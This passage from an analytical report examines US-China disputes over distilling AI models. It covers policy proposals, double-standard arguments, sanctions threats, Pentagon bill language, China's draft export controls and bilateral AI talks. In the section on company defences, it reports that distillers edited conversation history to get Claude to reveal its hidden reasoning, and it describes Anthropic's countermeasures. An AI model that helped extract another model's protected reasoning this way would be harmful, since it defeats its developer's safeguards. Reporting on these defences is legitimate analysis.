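Ben Thompson wants to resolve the inconsistency by allowing both kinds of copying. He argues that language models are themselves a distillation of the knowledge on the open internet, and questions who is wronged when someone distils them again. He proposes a US law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, and barring terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum". Willison welcomed the proposal as an answer to the laboratories' "hypocrisy".

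Thompson argues on practical grounds that nobody can reliably stop distillation, because it consists of ordinary queries. The present rules, he says, therefore mostly restrain the developers who choose to follow them. American makers of open-weight models comply with OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, fall behind Chinese competitors, and then distill Chinese models that may themselves have been distilled from American ones. He expects the leading companies to survive because they can compete on cost, the scale at which they serve their models, and the products they build around them.

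Authors would bear part of the burden of this bargain because they would lose their claims over training data. In return, the public would get more competition among AI developers, which would do little for songwriters. The law would also make Washington's treatment of China more unequal if Congress limited it to American companies. An American company would have a protected right to distill Claude, while a Chinese company could be punished for doing the same. Washington might defend that difference on national security grounds, but it could no longer say that its objection was to distillation without permission.

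Sequoia would keep the ban but have American developers of closed models sell training rights to approved companies in the West and allied countries. The rights could cover only certain abilities, and the models could be somewhat behind the newest ones. Sellers would verify buyers, meter and audit their use, and withhold the most sensitive biological and hacking skills. If no voluntary market appeared, the government could make selling these rights a condition of major federal AI contracts. Identity checks and the disruption of proxy networks would continue, to make distillation harder for foreign companies.

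Unlike Thompson's plan, Sequoia's gives developers an income from distillation. It would also keep control over dangerous abilities. But OpenAI and Anthropic can already grant permission, and they have had little reason to sell it to companies that would undercut them. The price would have to cover the revenue they expected to lose as customers left. A small open-weight developer might still find Kimi cheaper, since it would pay only for the computing power to generate the answers.

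Sequoia has also invested in companies on both sides of the proposed market. Reflection AI, an open-weight developer, would be a natural buyer, and OpenAI would be a seller. The essay praises Reflection's progress without mentioning the investment. Sequoia would probably benefit if the government adopted the plan. That doesn't make the essay's argument wrong, and its account of what the licences allow is accurate.

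### Where the charge still holds

As the ministry framed it, the charge fails. Nvidia and Thinking Machines used models whose developers had published the weights and allowed this kind of use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had forbidden what Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing. A government can consistently accept permitted use and object to forbidden use. American breaches of Alibaba's attribution rule, if any were found, would be minor by comparison.

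A stronger comparison for the ministry would be between Chinese and American companies that distil the same closed American models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. He also said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". xAI's Grok competes directly with ChatGPT, so unless OpenAI had given permission, xAI almost certainly broke the terms that DeepSeek is accused of breaking. US officials have not publicly called xAI's distillation theft.

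The US government has some answers to the charge of a double standard. OpenAI can sue xAI in an American court, while a judgment against Moonshot would be hard to enforce in China, which is a reason for the government to step in. In Sokhansanj's account of his testimony, Musk also did not mention false accounts, and xAI may have distilled on a small scale. But these answers work only if the offence is deception or evasion of a block, so they don't help an official who, like those Axios described, treats a breach of an American company's terms as theft in itself.

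US officials who say that Kimi K3 contains stolen American technology also face a contradiction. If they mean it literally, American companies that train on K3's answers are using stolen goods, yet the administration has defended open-weight models and treated such training as legitimate. Officials can avoid the contradiction by accepting that a model's answers are not property, but then "theft" is the wrong word for Moonshot's use of Claude's answers.

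The charge of a double standard therefore holds against the American language of theft, and against punishing Chinese companies for breaches of contract that Washington overlooks at home. It would hold against action over fraudulent accounts only if someone showed that American companies had used them too and gone unpunished. This distinction matters most for DeepSeek, because Sokhansanj thinks its comparatively few exchanges with Claude may be closer to what Musk says every AI company does. If so, the case for treating DeepSeek differently from xAI depends on how DeepSeek got its accounts.

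## Sanctions threats, countermeasures and talks

By early December 2026 the US government had not publicly sanctioned any company for distillation, and China had taken no publicly known step against an American company for distilling a Chinese model. Both governments tightened their controls on AI technology that autumn but gave other reasons. Their conduct suggests that China's commerce ministry made its claim to ward off sanctions on Chinese companies, not to stop American companies from distilling Chinese models.

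| US measure | Connection with distillation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | slight; the reported grounds against DeepSeek were military and intelligence ties | the White House held it back, June |
| Sanctions or designations for distillation | direct | officials threatened them in July; none known by early December |
| China FIREWALL Act | indirect; covers software built on Chinese models | not law by mid-October |
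| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | direct; covers models distilled from Chinese ones | not law by mid-October |
| Rule on Chinese access to computing abroad | none | in force since 19 November |
| Entity List designation of an Alibaba subsidiary and six other companies | none | announced 24 November |

### Threats against Chinese companies

The US had already passed up a chance to blacklist DeepSeek when the ministry first commented on American distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reported that the White House did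 not want to act before Trump's visit to China. TechRadar also predicted that a listing would anger American companies that use DeepSeek as a cheap alternative, and said China might retaliate by restricting minerals that chipmakers need.

All these reasons for caution existed before 27 July, so Washington's later restraint is poor evidence that the ministry's argument about double standards had any effect.

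Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most explicit threat in July. He wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to intellectual property theft, Axios reported. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Trump was also threatening to block American access to Chinese models. Unlike sanctions, which would punish the accused companies, a ban would mainly hurt American users. A White House official dismissed talk of a ban as speculation.

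An Entity List designation could do some of both if it also cut off American access, as Axios expects. But the list restricts what others may send to the company, and a designation might not stop people from downloading weights the company had already published.

### Bills on American use of Chinese models

Congress has gone further than the administration in trying to restrict American use of Chinese models, though only in government work. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, including the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October. The bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that built an office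 application on Qwen could still sell it to businesses, but not to federal agencies.

Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill is more relevant to the ministry's claim. It would require the Defense Department to ban models made by listed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. The ban would also cover "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs are substantially derived from a restricted model, including through distillation.

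Cursor's Composer 2, which began as Kimi K2.5's weights, would be a clear case. Nvidia's Lightning would be harder to classify. Chinese models helped generate most of the fine-tuning data whose source is named, but only a small disclosed share of the pre-training text. Inkling's status would also be uncertain, because Thinking Machines has not said how much of Kimi's output it used for the model. The Defense Department would have to decide how much counts as "substantially".

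A rule like this would also penalise disclosure, giving companies that now name their teacher models a reason to stop. Officials could identify Nvidia's teacher models from its model card, but they would struggle to catch a company that described the same data only as "synthetic", because the tests on finished models are unreliable.

Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, when Zhou found no broad commercial ban on Chinese models. Zhou still expects the proposals to have some effect, because companies that sell to the government may reduce their use of Chinese models in advance.

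### American companies' own defences

Anthropic and OpenAI have done more than the government to make distillation harder. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million Claude exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). That is about twelve times the total it reported in February, which covered a partly different group of companies.

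Zhou describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. One stops users from editing conversation history, which distillers had apparently done to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Another prevents older Claude models from reading newer ones' reasoning. Anthropic also reduces suspected distillers' quotas, closes their accounts and charges for some malicious requests even when Claude returns nothing useful. It said these measures had cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. If Anthropic could prove that distillers had obtained Claude's hidden reasoning, it would have a stronger trade secret claim.

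Anthropic puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but even a rate near that limit could affect many ordinary customers. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller and the system caught them all, a 0.1% rate would flag 1,000 distillers and 999 ordinary customers among a million accounts. About half of the flagged accounts would then belong to ordinary customers. Anthropic acknowledged that its measures could disrupt legitimate users.

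David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene soon. That may be one reason the government has not carried out Bessent's threat.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

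If that person is right, Z.AI was relying on outputs from American models for its next flagship, which is hard to reconcile with China's rejection of the accusations. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, who did not say how Z.AI had obtained such outputs before or how much it needed them. Z.AI was also able to release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design makes it perform like models three or four times as large.

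The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best US models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. On these figures, losing distillation would set DeepSeek back three to six months. This is close to Lambert's estimate of a few months, although that was for a specific field.

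A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips in data centres abroad, above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese developers had turned to renting such chips in other countries after earlier controls restricted their export to China. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. The Business Times reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

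These forecasts are not evidence about distillation. A developer that had never used an American model's answers would need the chips just as much.

On 24 November the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and six companies affiliated with the computing firm Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Anyone who wants to send these companies controlled US technology now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that they had already done so. The action was not a punishment for distillation, although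 it involved a company that US agencies had accused of it.

Washington issued the computing rule just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the new listings came days after the meeting. It was willing to annoy Beijing over chips, so fear of friction alone does not explain why it has sanctioned nobody for distillation. Another likely reason is that it has a weaker legal basis for punishing distillation than for controlling chip exports.

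### China's threatened countermeasures

In July the ministry said that China would take "all necessary measures" in response to any action causing "substantive harm" to its interests, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'* (2026). The wording does not commit China to any specific measure and applies only once Washington has acted. It is also a stock phrase, which the ministry used again the same day in a separate statement about a new 12.5% US tariff, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

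The ministry threatened countermeasures more firmly in September. In both months it was trying to deter the US government, and it did not threaten Nvidia or any other American developer for training on Chinese models.

China's main policy step was a draft revision of its list of controlled technology exports, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. The draft would add 23 AI technologies, including AI chip design and the core technologies of large language models, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. But China Daily, a state newspaper, described it in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) as a clear signal of China's resolve to protect its core technologies.

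The draft would affect different kinds of access in different ways:

- Technology that developers have already released as open source is exempt, so American companies could go on using the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi weights they have.
- Access through an API, app or website is also outside the controls.
- Installing a model on a foreign customer's own computers could require permission. Private transfers of weights would presumably fall under this heading, and training data might count as a core technology too.
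- Future exports involving open-source AI could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licences.

The last point may matter most. If developers need a licence to publish new weights, the government could later stop granting it, even if it grants it automatically at first. China could then limit foreign access to its most advanced models, a step that Reuters had reported Chinese authorities were discussing.

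So far the draft has not stopped open releases. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 while the draft was pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. Given the timing, five weeks after the ministry's September threat, China may have wanted something to bargain with. But the draft exempts the open weights and API access that make distillation possible, which a government trying to punish American distillation would not have done.

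### If China closed its new models

A halt to new Chinese open-weight releases would hurt American developers gradually. Nvidia would still have its synthetic datasets and the older models that generated them. Some older models remain good teachers, as Alibaba's QwQ-32B does for reasoning, but existing models would fall further behind the frontier each year.

American companies could still buy answers from newer Chinese models through an API. They would face roughly the limits that Chinese developers face with Claude, and the Chinese developer could forbid them to train on the answers. API access would not be enough for companies that fine-tune weights, as Cursor does, so they would need another base model. One American alternative is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October, according to Zhou.

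### The AI dialogue

The ministry also asked for more dialogue on AI in its July statement. Trump and Xi had already agreed to start new talks on AI safety at their May summit in Beijing, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The talks took place in New York on 20 September, less than two weeks after the distillation advisory. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism.

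During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the presidents made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue's subject as risks and benefits, and neither mentions distillation.

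On 10 November, Bessent gave a more detailed agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the November round or said which incidents they would report to each other, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

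The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately.

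There is no public sign that the two sides discussed distillation in New York, Washington or Shenzhen. They may have done so privately, since Bessent and Greer had both accused Chinese companies of theft in July. Officials have described only one exchange on the subject, the July meeting with Chinese regulators in Chengdu.
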